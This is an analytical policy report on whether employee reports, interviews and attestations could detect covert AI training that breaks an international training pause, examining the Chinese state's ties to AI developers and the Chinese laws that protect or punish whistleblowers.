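# Employee reporting at AI developers in China and other authoritarian states as evidence of a training pause

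## How employees could reveal a broken training pause

A training pause is a commitment by an AI developer or a state to temporarily stop training AI models above an agreed limit. Training is the stage in which a model gains its abilities. Thousands of specialised chips process a very large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers. Engineers measure the size of the job in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that the chips carry out. People who favour a pause want time to learn how to make stronger systems safe before anyone builds them. As in arms control, a party that secretly continues while the others stop could gain an advantage, so nobody wants to stop without a way to detect cheating. Employees offer one such way, because somebody has to carry out the hidden training and may report it.

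*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a pause that the United States and China would lead. Members would stop all training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would need approval and monitoring for anything between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit would prevent members from repeating even the training run of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the estimate the paper uses.

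No government has signed anything like this. The closest example is a delay that one company imposed on itself. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to an announcement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay on November 30. Rivals have no direct way to check the announcement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, and calls them the key step for making such commitments verifiable.

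*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls an outright pause infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That objection would be somewhat weaker if outsiders could tell whether such a state was keeping to a pause it had agreed to. The verifier is the foreign government or international body that checks this.

### Why outsiders could miss it

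Covert training is training that breaks a pause and is hidden from the other parties. A company may hide it from its own government as well as from foreigners, or the government itself may hide it.

A state that breaks a training pause may be able to hide it from other states. Large-scale computing, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes to mean thousands of AI chips running for several months, uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat. Other states can look for signs of it from outside using satellites and intercepted signals, known in arms control as national technical means. But *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews the methods that don't need the suspected state's consent and describes a way around each. A builder can hide waste heat from infrared cameras by putting the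 data centre underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water. Building it inside a power plant masks its electricity use. Shell companies can disguise the purchases, and chips made at home never pass through foreign customs.

A violator may not need a hidden building, because the chips that answer users' questions can also train a new model, and satellite photographs look the same either way. Power readings help a little, though Baker and colleagues consider them too coarse to show what a data centre is doing. A violator could also spread one training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state breaking an agreement might well do this, which is one reason they prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres. They add that a model kept for internal use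 is harder to monitor than a released one.

Researchers have proposed security features inside AI chips, and devices attached to them, that would show what the chips compute. Baker and colleagues judge that a violator could probably get around both until research on them is much further along. Talking to staff needs no new technology. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) describes 28 ways to check limits on AI research, which is harder to police than large training runs, and rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the most effective for finding covert projects.

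### Reports, interviews and attestations

A whistleblower is an insider who deliberately reports a breach to someone able to act on it. A reporting channel is the route the report takes, whether to an office in the company, an authority, a journalist or a verifier. Wasil and colleagues group whistleblowers with satellites because a foreign government needs nobody's permission to receive a report. They also warn that a determined state may physically or digitally block its employees from making contact.

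Verifiers can interview employees instead of waiting for them to come forward. Staff may unintentionally reveal a breach if their accounts conflict or if an engineer cannot explain what a cluster of chips was doing in a given month. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees what their employer has declared about their own work and asking whether it is right. An employee who knows of no breach could then still expose a false declaration. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent, since its inspectors may interview staff at the facilities they visit, as Scher notes. However, interviews depend on the host state's cooperation, and a group with time to prepare can rehearse a story.

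An attestation is a signed statement by an employee that, to their knowledge, no covert training is taking place. Scher would have developers submit these periodically, with five or more signatories from different divisions. The proposal follows the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law under which chief executives and finance chiefs certify their company's accounts and face criminal penalties for lying. Attestations require few resources, but Scher expects them to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. Managers could get honest signatures from employees they had kept away from the secret project, and the threat of prosecution deters false statements only if prosecutors want covert training exposed.

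### Four conditions

To change a verifier's mind, an employee must know of the breach, be able to reach a recipient, be able to bear the consequences of reporting, and convince the recipient that the report is true. The following sections discuss these four conditions in order.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 well-known whistleblowers in cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% worked for the organisation at fault, and at least 90% understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Half first reported to someone inside the organisation, but by their last attempt more than 80% had gone outside it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats. Many had doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

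The lists that Beri and Baker sampled include only whistleblowers who became famous, so the figures don't measure how many employees knew something and kept quiet. Most of these whistleblowers suffered for reporting, even though 73% of the cases took place in the United States, which has an independent press and courts.

Speed also matters because a verifier cares about detection probability, the chance that any breach would come to light within a stated period, and for a pause that period is short. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is quick enough for misconduct that lasts about three years, the sample's median for continuing misconduct with a known end date, but a training run of a few months could be over before the first report.

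### How many people would know

Baker and colleagues counted the names in the published contributor lists of three leading models. OpenAI's GPT-4 had 85 core contributors out of 287 in total, Meta's Llama 3 had 222 out of 529, and Google DeepMind's Gemini had 712 out of 1,254. If a covert run needed a team of that size, the violator would have to keep several hundred people quiet, because the verifier would need only one of them to talk. How much their silence would prove has to be calculated separately.

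The counts are a rough guide at best. The three companies, none of them Chinese, defined "contributor" differently, and OpenAI's list appears to leave out the Microsoft staff who designed and managed the infrastructure for GPT-4's training. All three models were also public products, so people were presumably glad to be credited. The organiser of a covert run would have good reason to use fewer people, and Baker and colleagues expect a careful violator to use a small group, vet it well and keep it under surveillance.

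The models are also old (GPT-4 dates from 2023), and AI now does much of the work. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI has gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect. Once they can do all of it, a secret project will still need chips but hardly any human researchers.

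That would still leave some witnesses. Baker and colleagues think people may remain as leaders, as overseers of AI systems and as the staff who build and maintain data centres, and the contributor lists probably leave out most of the building and maintenance staff. Who could notice a breach depends on how the violator goes about it:

| How the violator trains covertly | Staff who could notice |
|---|---|
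| Declares a training run but describes it falsely | Researchers and engineers on the run; specialists who defeat the monitoring equipment; executives and officials who order or coordinate the breach |
| Uses a known data centre for a run it does not declare | Researchers and engineers, including those on a legitimate project that serves as cover; specialists who defeat the monitoring; executives and officials; managers of the computing cluster |
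| Builds or fills a data centre that it does not declare | Researchers and engineers; specialists who defeat the monitoring; executives and officials; construction, maintenance and security staff; suppliers of chips, energy and equipment; designers of the cluster; finance, procurement and legal staff |

Hiding a data centre from satellites tends to increase the number of people who know about it. Baker and colleagues point out that building one under the sea requires one of the few firms that have done so before. Putting one underground or inside another kind of facility would probably take more accomplices and more money.

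These people would know different things. A researcher knows what the chips are computing, although a manager may have said that the run is approved. An electrician knows that a hall full of chips exists but may not know what runs on them. Someone in procurement may know only that an unfamiliar subsidiary keeps buying cooling equipment. The usefulness of a partial report depends on the rules of the pause. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members may not gather the equivalent of more than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored sites, so the electrician could report a breach without knowing what the chips were running. If a pause limits training alone, the same report gives the verifier only a place to look.

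The argument so far assumes that an employee who knows something is free to act on it. In China, Russia and the Gulf states, the government has strong control over the courts, the press and the border, and often over the developer. It can punish the employee, stop a witness from leaving the country and deny the story when it comes out. Baker and colleagues are unsure whether rewards, training or offers of asylum would overcome a major effort to divide up knowledge and secure loyalty. Employee evidence may fail wholly, partly or not at all in such states, and there is no reason to expect the same result for a secret that the government shares with fifty vetted engineers as for a company's private cheating, which the government might be glad to hear about.

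## How the Chinese state is involved in AI developers

Covert training is a company breach if the developer hides it from its own government as well as from foreigners, and a state-ordered breach if that government ordered or approved it. An employee who reports a state-ordered breach to officials is complaining to the people responsible for it.

Which kind is more likely depends partly on how the state and the developers are connected. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a commercial data provider's study of company filings, covers five leading start-ups, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. All five have some mixture of money from founders, big technology companies and the state, and WireScreen's analysts think "private or state-owned?" is the wrong question. The state and the developers are also connected in ways other than shareholding, but there is little public evidence about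 several of these.

### Party organisations

The Communist Party has branches, called cells, inside many private companies. Ma (2025), in *“Informal Regulation” of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building*, studied them in the country's top 100 internet firms as of 2020. A firm with at least three Party members is supposed to have a cell. Local Party committees press firms to set one up but have seldom punished those that failed to. The Party's constitution requires cells to carry out Party policy and oversee the firm's compliance with the law. Local Party officials can use cells to influence who becomes a manager and how a platform moderates content. Firms take part willingly when a cell brings them closer to policymakers or eases regulatory pressure, and lose interest when it becomes a nuisance.

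This influence is real, but it concerns appointments and content. Ma's list of firms also predates DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023, so it is a guess that Party cells work the same way at AI start-ups. It is even less certain that they have any say in what a company trains. China has about 100 million Party members, so even a small developer probably employs at least three. But WireScreen counts only seven members among 52 leading figures in Chinese AI, and just one of them is a chief executive.

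An employee with something to report can take it to the secretary of the company's Party cell, whose duties include checking that the company obeys the law. But the secretary usually works for the company too, so complaining to them about management is risky.

### State shareholdings and special shares

No government body directly owns shares in Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. WireScreen traced the owners of its 13 direct shareholders and found 18 government bodies that together hold 18.1%, from the national pension fund (7.4%) to a district office (0.1%). They hold these stakes through funds and partnerships, and a pension fund that owns part of an investment fund is unlikely to hear about individual training runs. State ownership is easier to see at Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University. The university still owns 3.5%, and government bodies own another 4.9%. Eight shareholders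 who vote together and hold a combined 30.2% control the company.

The state's stake in DeepSeek was the smallest of the three in August 2026, at 0.28%. A national AI fund holds the stake and, on the reported terms, was the only outside investor with a vote. The other investors in DeepSeek's first funding round, in June, had to invest through an entity that Liang controls, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years. The fund can't outvote Liang, the founder, who has 81.6%, but its vote may help the state get information, since a voting shareholder can normally attend meetings and ask questions.

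In the second round, in October, state investors supplied about 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan raised, up from 2% in the first round, according to *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. That article summarizes The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, which reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life each invested between 2 and 8 billion yuan. 凤凰网 gives the no-vote terms for the first round only, so it is unclear whether the state investors in the second round gained any formal power.

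Special management shares, often called golden shares, are a more direct tool. Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* explains that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, ordered online news services to adopt the system in 2017. A state fund buys about 1% of a company and receives a board seat, a veto over important decisions or both, according to Sawt Beirut. State bodies took two such stakes in units of Alibaba in late 2022. A state media group bought into the video service Youku and put one of its own managers on the board. A fund set up by the regulator bought into a Guangzhou unit, reportedly to tighten control over content at Youku and a web browser, as Inquirer's *China acquires 'golden shares' in two Alibaba units* recounts. Sayari (2026) found in company records that the unit then gained a director with the same name as a mid-level official at the regulator.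 These stakes are evidence of control over what people watch and read. Concluding from them that the state directs the training of Alibaba's Qwen models would require a fairly long inference.

### Funding, computing and the screening of investors

Cities compete to own stakes in successful developers. Zhipu raised more than 1 billion yuan in March 2025 from backers that included state funds in Hangzhou and investors from Zhuhai and Chengdu, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Zhipu AI Secures 140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025). When Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, Beijing's municipal government celebrated the listing in *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) as proof that the city was at the front of the global race.

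The state also supports developers with computing power. Several Chinese cities give companies vouchers that cover part of their computing bills, and the state telecoms operators that bought into DeepSeek run many data centres. A developer that trains in a state operator's data centre would find it harder to hide the run from the state, because the operator's staff could notice it. A large covert run there is therefore more likely to have official approval.

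Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’* argues that firms such as DeepSeek must align themselves with the Party's missions if they want state support. This is a plausible interpretation of policy, but it doesn't document orders given to firms. eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO* reports a more specific allegation by US officials, that Zhipu worked with China's military. It also reports that the Commerce Department restricted exports to the company.

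The state also influences who else may invest. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, officials in Zhejiang, its home province, began screening potential investors before they could meet the management, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. Beijing later made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company, and moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). These measures seem intended to keep technology from leaking, but they also remove a possible way to detect covert training. A foreign owner would have its own directors and auditors, and an employee could report a breach to them without going to the Chinese authorities.

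### The duty to assist intelligence work

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 applies even to companies with no state ownership. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they know about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for this help.

The best-known argument over the law concerns Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment, AI chips and AI models. American officials have argued that Huawei could not refuse a request to spy through its equipment. Huawei denies receiving such a request and says it would refuse one. It also says that its employees own it through a trade union committee. Critics answer that Chinese unions belong to a federation under the Party, so the arrangement does not show who controls the company.

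The text states the duty clearly, but how far it applies to AI training is open to interpretation. Training a better commercial chatbot is not obviously intelligence work, but training a model to break into foreign networks probably is. An agency could ask a developer to help with such a model, and the staff would be legally required to keep the work secret. The words "in accordance with the law" formally limit the duty, but a company relying on them would have to argue against a security agency in courts that the Party controls.

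### Rivals with their own ambitions

Chinese developers are not simply arms of the state. Before DeepSeek's first funding round, the press expected a state chip fund known as the Big Fund to lead it. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, led the round instead, with around 20 billion yuan of his own money out of about 50 billion. A source told Jiang that Liang wanted DeepSeek to work only on things that make models more intelligent.

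The companies also compete hard. Tencent has invested in all five of the start-ups that WireScreen studied and Alibaba in three, while both build frontier models of their own. Competition gives a developer a commercial reason to cheat on a pause without telling Beijing, particularly if its founder has voting control and cares mostly about building stronger models. It also gives rivals a reason to inform on one another. So the more independent the companies are, the more likely one is to break the pause on its own, and the more useful employee reports would be to the government.

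### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot AI

In September 2026 the Chinese state appeared to turn against two of its most admired developers. The trigger was a 154-page report that Anthropic published on September 10. Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of secretly relaying their customers' requests to its Claude models and collecting the answers. Using one model's output to improve another is called distillation.

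On September 22, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the Cyberspace Administration was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, citing people with knowledge of the matter. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reported that the regulator had summoned all seven developers and then concentrated on these two. Officials had questioned staff at both and had not decided on any penalty. Neither company had commented publicly. *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* (Rahmoune, 2026) reported that other Chinese AI companies had begun their own audits. The account rests on unnamed sources and on other outlets repeating it.

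Stan notes that the investigation did not focus on Alibaba, although Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of the roughly 190 million exchanges that Anthropic counted, against about 23 million for Moonshot and 12 million for DeepSeek. *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社), relays Western press reports that officials worried Chinese military, police and company data had reached an American firm. Distillation itself had not bothered the government much. When American officials threatened sanctions over it in the summer, the Commerce Ministry called it common in both countries, in a statement that the US research centre CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. US agencies said on September 8 that Beijing may have known about the distillation.

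Earlier enforcement followed a similar pattern. In April 2026 the regulator penalised CapCut and two other apps for failing to label AI-generated content, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026). In July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* entry, it announced results from an investigation, classed as content moderation, that involved Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek. The state evidently acts against its own developers, even famous ones, when they threaten something it cares about. It would probably also act against a company that breached the pause if the leadership wanted the pause to hold. But the September inquiry began with evidence published by a foreign company, so it shows that Chinese officials will follow up an accusation but not whether they would have listened to an engineer who brought them the same facts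 a month earlier.

### One engineer, two breaches

Suppose China has joined a training pause, and an engineer at a private developer in Hangzhou looks after a cluster of AI chips that is supposed to be answering users' questions. For three weeks, most of the chips have instead been exchanging data in the pattern of a large training run.

If a company breaks the pause without the central government's knowledge, an engineer there can report it to the central government. Reporting to the managers would not help, since they ordered the run, but the central government has good reason to listen because the company has deceived it and exposed China to an accusation of cheating. City officials are a worse choice if the city has invested in the company or boasts about it. During China's campaign against smog in the 2010s, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions to protect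 their factories until Beijing sent its own inspectors. If the report reaches the central government, officials can stop the run and punish the company without telling anyone abroad. That would end the breach, which is most of what a verifier wants, but the verifier would not learn about it.

Worse, Chinese officials who hear about the training run might decide they want the model and let the training continue. The company's breach would then become a state-ordered one, and the officials would know the name of the engineer who objected.

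If the state ordered the breach of the pause from the start, an engineer's report of it is useless inside China, because the company's Party secretary, the regulator, the police, the courts and the press all answer to the leadership that approved the training. Officials would learn only that the engineer can't be trusted with secrets. A report might still help if one ministry or part of the military acted without telling the top leadership, but the engineer would need to know who had been told. Otherwise, only recipients abroad could use the information, and contacting them may be a crime under China's secrecy laws.

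An engineer may be unable to tell whether the state approved a training run that breaks the pause. A manager can falsely claim official approval, and the engineer cannot easily check with a ministry. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a probability *q* that the state approved the run. Reporting to Beijing brings a benefit *B* if the state did not know about the run and a punishment *C* if it did. Reporting is worthwhile only if (1 − *q*)*B* is greater than *qC*, which means that *q* must be below *B*/(*B* + *C*). If *C* is ten times as large as *B*, *q* must be below 1/11, or about 9%.

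This leaves out much, including retaliation by the company, but it shows how the state's visible connections to a developer could suppress reports even of breaches the state doesn't know about. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes AI leaders being invited to high-level Party meetings. Such an invitation, or China Mobile's name on a shareholder list, is weak evidence that the state ordered a particular training run. Yet either could easily push a nervous employee's estimate of that chance past 9%.

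### What staff think they are working on

State approval can also affect whether employees recognise a training run as a breach. The simplest way to keep them from recognising it is to call the run an authorised exception. A manager might say that the pause allows national security research, or that the foreign parties have privately agreed to the project. Most engineers cannot check such claims, and in other work it would be reasonable to believe an employer who says the permits are in order.

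Others might understand that the training breaks the agreement and approve of it. Engineers who have spent years working around American chip controls may suspect that the Americans are cheating too. They could see secret training as a patriotic duty, and reporting it to a foreign verifier as helping the country that tried to hold them back. No one knows how many Chinese engineers would feel this way. Some could just as well decide that breaking the agreement endangers China along with everyone else.

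A third group might never have heard of the limit. The government could sign a pledge abroad and barely publicize it at home. If no Chinese regulation repeated the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, an engineer working on a larger training run would have no rule to compare it with.

These beliefs also affect other kinds of employee evidence. An engineer who believes the training run is an authorised exception to the pause can sign, in good faith, an attestation that no covert training is taking place, which would mislead the verifier. The same engineer could be unusually helpful in an interview, because people who see nothing wrong with a project have less reason to hide it. A verifier would therefore do better to ask what the chips were running in a given month than whether anyone had broken the pause.

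## What Chinese law protects and what it punishes

Chinese officials could lawfully punish almost any useful report of covert training to a foreign verifier. Reports to the Chinese authorities have more protection on paper, but very little of it covers dangerous AI training. Because Chinese courts answer to the Party, an engineer can't tell from the law alone what would happen to them if they reported.

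### Reporting to the Chinese authorities

Article 41 of China's constitution gives citizens the right to criticise any state body or official and to report officials who break the law or neglect their duties. The responsible body must look into the facts, and nobody may retaliate. The right does not extend to people who fabricate or distort facts to frame someone. Under Article 254 of the Criminal Law, officials who abuse their power to retaliate against an informant face up to two years in prison, or two to seven years in serious cases.

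Both articles concern officials. An engineer who reports the chief executive of a private developer has to rely on the Criminal Procedure Law, under which anyone may report a crime to the police, prosecutors or courts. Those bodies must protect the informant and close relatives, and keep the informant's name secret on request. But the law helps only if the engineer has seen a crime, and signing a pause would not in itself make large training runs a crime in China, or even an administrative offence. Until China passed a rule against them, an engineer who told the police about a 10²⁵ FLOP run would be reporting something legal.

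Confidentiality also has limits. Safecall, which advises companies on reporting hotlines, warns that the authorities may require a company to disclose a whistleblower's identity in some legal proceedings or where national security is at stake. A report of covert training could easily be treated as a national security matter.

The state does pay for information it wants. Under rules from 2016, people who report corruption and other crimes by officials can normally receive up to 200,000 yuan, and more for exceptional help. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for whistleblower schemes with large rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations or major risks. Several sectors have schemes of this kind:

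| Scheme | Who receives the report | What the informant gets | If someone retaliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct by officials | The responsible state body, its superiors or the anti-corruption authorities | Confidentiality, protection and a possible reward | Prison for officials who abuse their power to take revenge |
| Workplace safety | Emergency management departments and other safety regulators | Confidentiality and 15% of the fine, from 3,000 to 300,000 yuan | The employer may not cut pay or dismiss the employee, who can bring a labour claim |
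| Market regulation, including food, drugs and product safety | Market regulators | Confidentiality and 1% to 5% of the fine, up to 1 million yuan, with higher rates possible for insiders | An ordinary labour claim |
| Companies that the central government owns | The company's own reporting office | Confidentiality and a possible reward | The rules ban retaliation, but enforcement varies between companies |

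The workplace safety scheme comes closest to what an engineer would need, because the Work Safety Law explicitly protects employees who report their own employer. But the scheme is about accidents, so a technician could earn a reward for reporting a blocked fire exit in a data hall but not for reporting that a model was being trained there.

The 2022 rules for central state companies cover China Mobile and China Telecom. A technician who noticed an unapproved training run at one of their data centres would have an office to report it to, and the rules formally ban retaliation. The rules do not cover staff at private developers such as DeepSeek.

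If a private employer fires an informant, the usual remedy is labour arbitration. A successful employee can ask for the job back or take double severance, which is two months' pay for each year worked. After four years that would be eight months' pay, which is modest compensation for losing a career in a small industry. A well-paid engineer would get less because the law caps the monthly figure at three times the local average wage.

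### AI rules and company policies

China has no general AI law. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The Cybersecurity Law now has an article on AI, Article 20, which directs the state to support innovation and strengthen risk prevention but creates no detailed duties for companies.

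Ten government agencies issued trial measures on AI ethics reviews in April 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* explains that the system relies mainly on institutions reviewing their own work. An engineer who objected to a training run would therefore probably have to raise it with a committee the employer had set up. Rules from 2023 let users of generative AI services complain to regulators, but a model still in training has no users.

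Voluntary commitments add little protection. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised measures such as safety teams, testing and transparency, but no protection for staff who report a dangerous training run. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, compared whistleblowing systems at seven developers, including DeepSeek and Zhipu. At the time, only OpenAI had published its full policy. AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* reported that the institute had called on every AI company to do the same.

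No known public Chinese rule, official draft, industry commitment or company policy specifically protects employees who report dangerous training. California has had such protections since January 2026, under a law for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a summary by METR (2026), a US group that evaluates AI models. Chinese developers may have internal policies that they don't publish. Tencent and Alibaba have long run hotlines for reports of bribery and fraud, and an engineer could try one of these to report a dangerous training run, unless top management had ordered it.

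### State secrets and "intelligence"

A different set of laws applies when an employee tells a foreigner. The current State Secrets Law took effect in May 2024. Article 2 defines a state secret as a matter vital to national security and interests that officials have identified through legal procedures, and that only a limited group may know for a given time (Lexis China's translation, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets*, 2024). Article 13 lists the fields covered, including economic development and science and technology. The definition is so broad that the government has discretion over whom to prosecute, according to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024).

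A private developer can't declare its work a state secret on its own authority. Article 17 of the state secrets law, reproduced in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024), gives the power to classify to central, provincial and city authorities and to bodies they authorise. But Article 18 requires an organisation that handles another body's secret to classify the resulting material at the matching level. If a ministry classifies a training project and gives it to a developer, the developer's own training logs can therefore become state secrets.

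The definition of state secrets therefore fits well when the state ordered the breach. It fits less well when a company breaches the pause on its own, since officials can't have classified a run they don't know about. The company's staff could still be prosecuted, because the main criminal offence covers more than state secrets.

Article 111 of the Criminal Law makes it a crime to steal, spy out, buy or illegally supply state secrets *or intelligence* for an institution, organisation or individual outside China. The normal sentence is five to ten years in prison. It rises to between ten years and life if the circumstances are especially serious, and falls to five years or less if they are minor. Article 113 allows the death penalty when the harm is particularly grave.

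In a 2001 interpretation, the Supreme People's Court defined "intelligence" as matters that concern national security and interests and that the authorities have not made public, or that should not become public under the relevant rules. For example, the fact that a cluster in Hangzhou spent October training a new model would not be public. Whether it concerns national interests might be debatable today, but it would be much less so after China had promised other governments to stop such training, because the news could expose China to sanctions or end the agreement. A pause would therefore make the engineer's information more useful to foreigners and make it easier to prosecute the engineer for sharing it.

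Article 111 has no exception for disclosure in the public interest. An engineer who told the truth, took no money and wanted to prevent a catastrophe could still be convicted for supplying the information. A court could consider motive when sentencing.

Chinese law punishes disclosure inside the country less severely than disclosure abroad. Under Article 398, people who leak state secrets face up to three years in prison, or three to seven in especially serious cases, and the article doesn't mention "intelligence". Under the 2001 interpretation, posting a state secret online falls under Article 398, while sending it to a foreign body falls under Article 111. An engineer who posted on a Chinese website about an unclassified training run at their company would avoid both secrecy articles, at least on a literal reading, though censors might delete the post within minutes. The engineer could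 get five years or more for sending the same post to a foreign verifier.

### Deciding what was secret after the arrest

An engineer can't reliably tell in advance which information is secret. Article 22 of the State Secrets Law requires organisations to mark secret documents, but officials often do this badly. CBL Translations describes agencies that copy the text of a document without its label, and recipients who are then punished for disclosing it. Under the court's 2001 interpretation, a person who supplies unmarked material can still be guilty of supplying state secrets under Article 111 if they knew, or should have known, that it concerned national security and interests.

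Article 53 then lets investigators ask the national or provincial secrecy department whether the information in a suspected leak was a state secret. Article 38 of the Counter-Espionage Law provides for a similar ruling on "state secrets or intelligence" and an assessment of the harm. The department is supposed to determine whether the information was already secret, but it rules after there is a suspect, and it belongs to the same state that is seeking the conviction. Courts under Party control are unlikely to overrule it.

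In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over the purchase of a commercial database on Chinese oil wells. The defence argued that officials had classified the database only after the deal.

Article 36 of the State Secrets Law also requires organisations to protect data that become state secrets once gathered and linked. A verifier would want a power bill, a chip delivery record and a staff rota because together they could reveal a covert training run, even if each is trivial on its own.

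### Espionage without a secret

The Counter-Espionage Law has an even wider definition. Legislators revised Article 4 in 2023 to cover more than state secrets and intelligence. Illegally supplying any other papers, data or objects that bear on the country's security or interests can also be espionage, according to the official English text in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023). For a Chinese citizen's act to count, an overseas organisation or individual must have instigated it, funded it or colluded in it.

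An engineer who sends one unsolicited message might argue that nobody instigated it and there was no collusion. The argument gets weaker if the verifier replies with a question and the engineer answers. If the verifier publicly asks for reports or offers a reward, that might count as instigation from the start. And if the verifier passes its questions through an intelligence agency, prosecutors could charge the engineer under Article 110 of the Criminal Law, which punishes accepting a task from an espionage organisation with ten years to life in prison, or three to ten years in minor cases.

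When the conduct falls short of a crime, state security officers can detain the person without trial for up to 15 days and impose a fine, also without trial, of up to 50,000 yuan, or more if the illegal gains were larger. Zhong Lun's *Navigating China's National Security Compliance* points out that the state security organs have both administrative and criminal powers of investigation. The same agency can therefore start with a short detention and later turn it into a criminal case, which gives it a way to pressure a suspect.

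### Company data and trade secrets

The Data Security Law of 2021 is less threatening to an individual. Article 36 forbids organisations and people in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The staff responsible face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 500,000 if the consequences are serious. An international verifier may not count as a law-enforcement body, although the case for treating it as one is stronger if its findings lead to sanctions. The law also regulates "important data" and "core data", which concern national security, vital parts of the economy or major public interests in the case of core data. A company that mishandles core data can be fined up to 10 million yuan, and prosecuted if the mishandling amounts to a crime.

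Trade secret law matters more. Since 2021, Article 219-1 of the Criminal Law has punished anyone who steals, obtains by spying, buys or illegally supplies a trade secret for a foreign organisation or person. The sentence is up to five years in prison, and more than five in serious cases. Prosecutors don't have to show that the company lost money to prove the basic offence. Training logs, chip schedules and model designs are plausible trade secrets, so a developer that broke the pause without Beijing's knowledge could use the police against the employee who exposed it.

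Prosecutors can also switch between state-secret and commercial-secret allegations. In 2009 Chinese officers detained four employees of the mining company Rio Tinto on suspicion of stealing state secrets during iron ore price negotiations. Prosecutors instead charged them with bribery and stealing commercial secrets, and in 2010 a Shanghai court sentenced them to between seven and 14 years in prison. The bribery convictions account for much of that time, so the sentences are a poor guide to what an unpaid informant would get. But the case shows that someone suspected of stealing state secrets can still go to prison if prosecutors decide to treat the information as a commercial secret.

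### The draft export controls of October 2026

China is adding AI to its controls on technology exports. On October 16, the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry proposed banning or restricting exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI (商务部, 2026). The public could comment until November 15. Exporters must register their transactions with the Commerce Ministry from the day of the announcement until the final list takes effect.

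Some entries have numerical limits. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the technology behind a large model would need an export licence if the model meets any one of three conditions: it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, it has at least 2 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), or it is among the world's ten most capable models. Three Chinese models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0, exceed the parameter limit. Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt. This covers the open versions of Kimi and Qwen, as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the top ten, but not ERNIE, which is closed. The exemption would not apply to a covertly trained model, because it would be unpublished.

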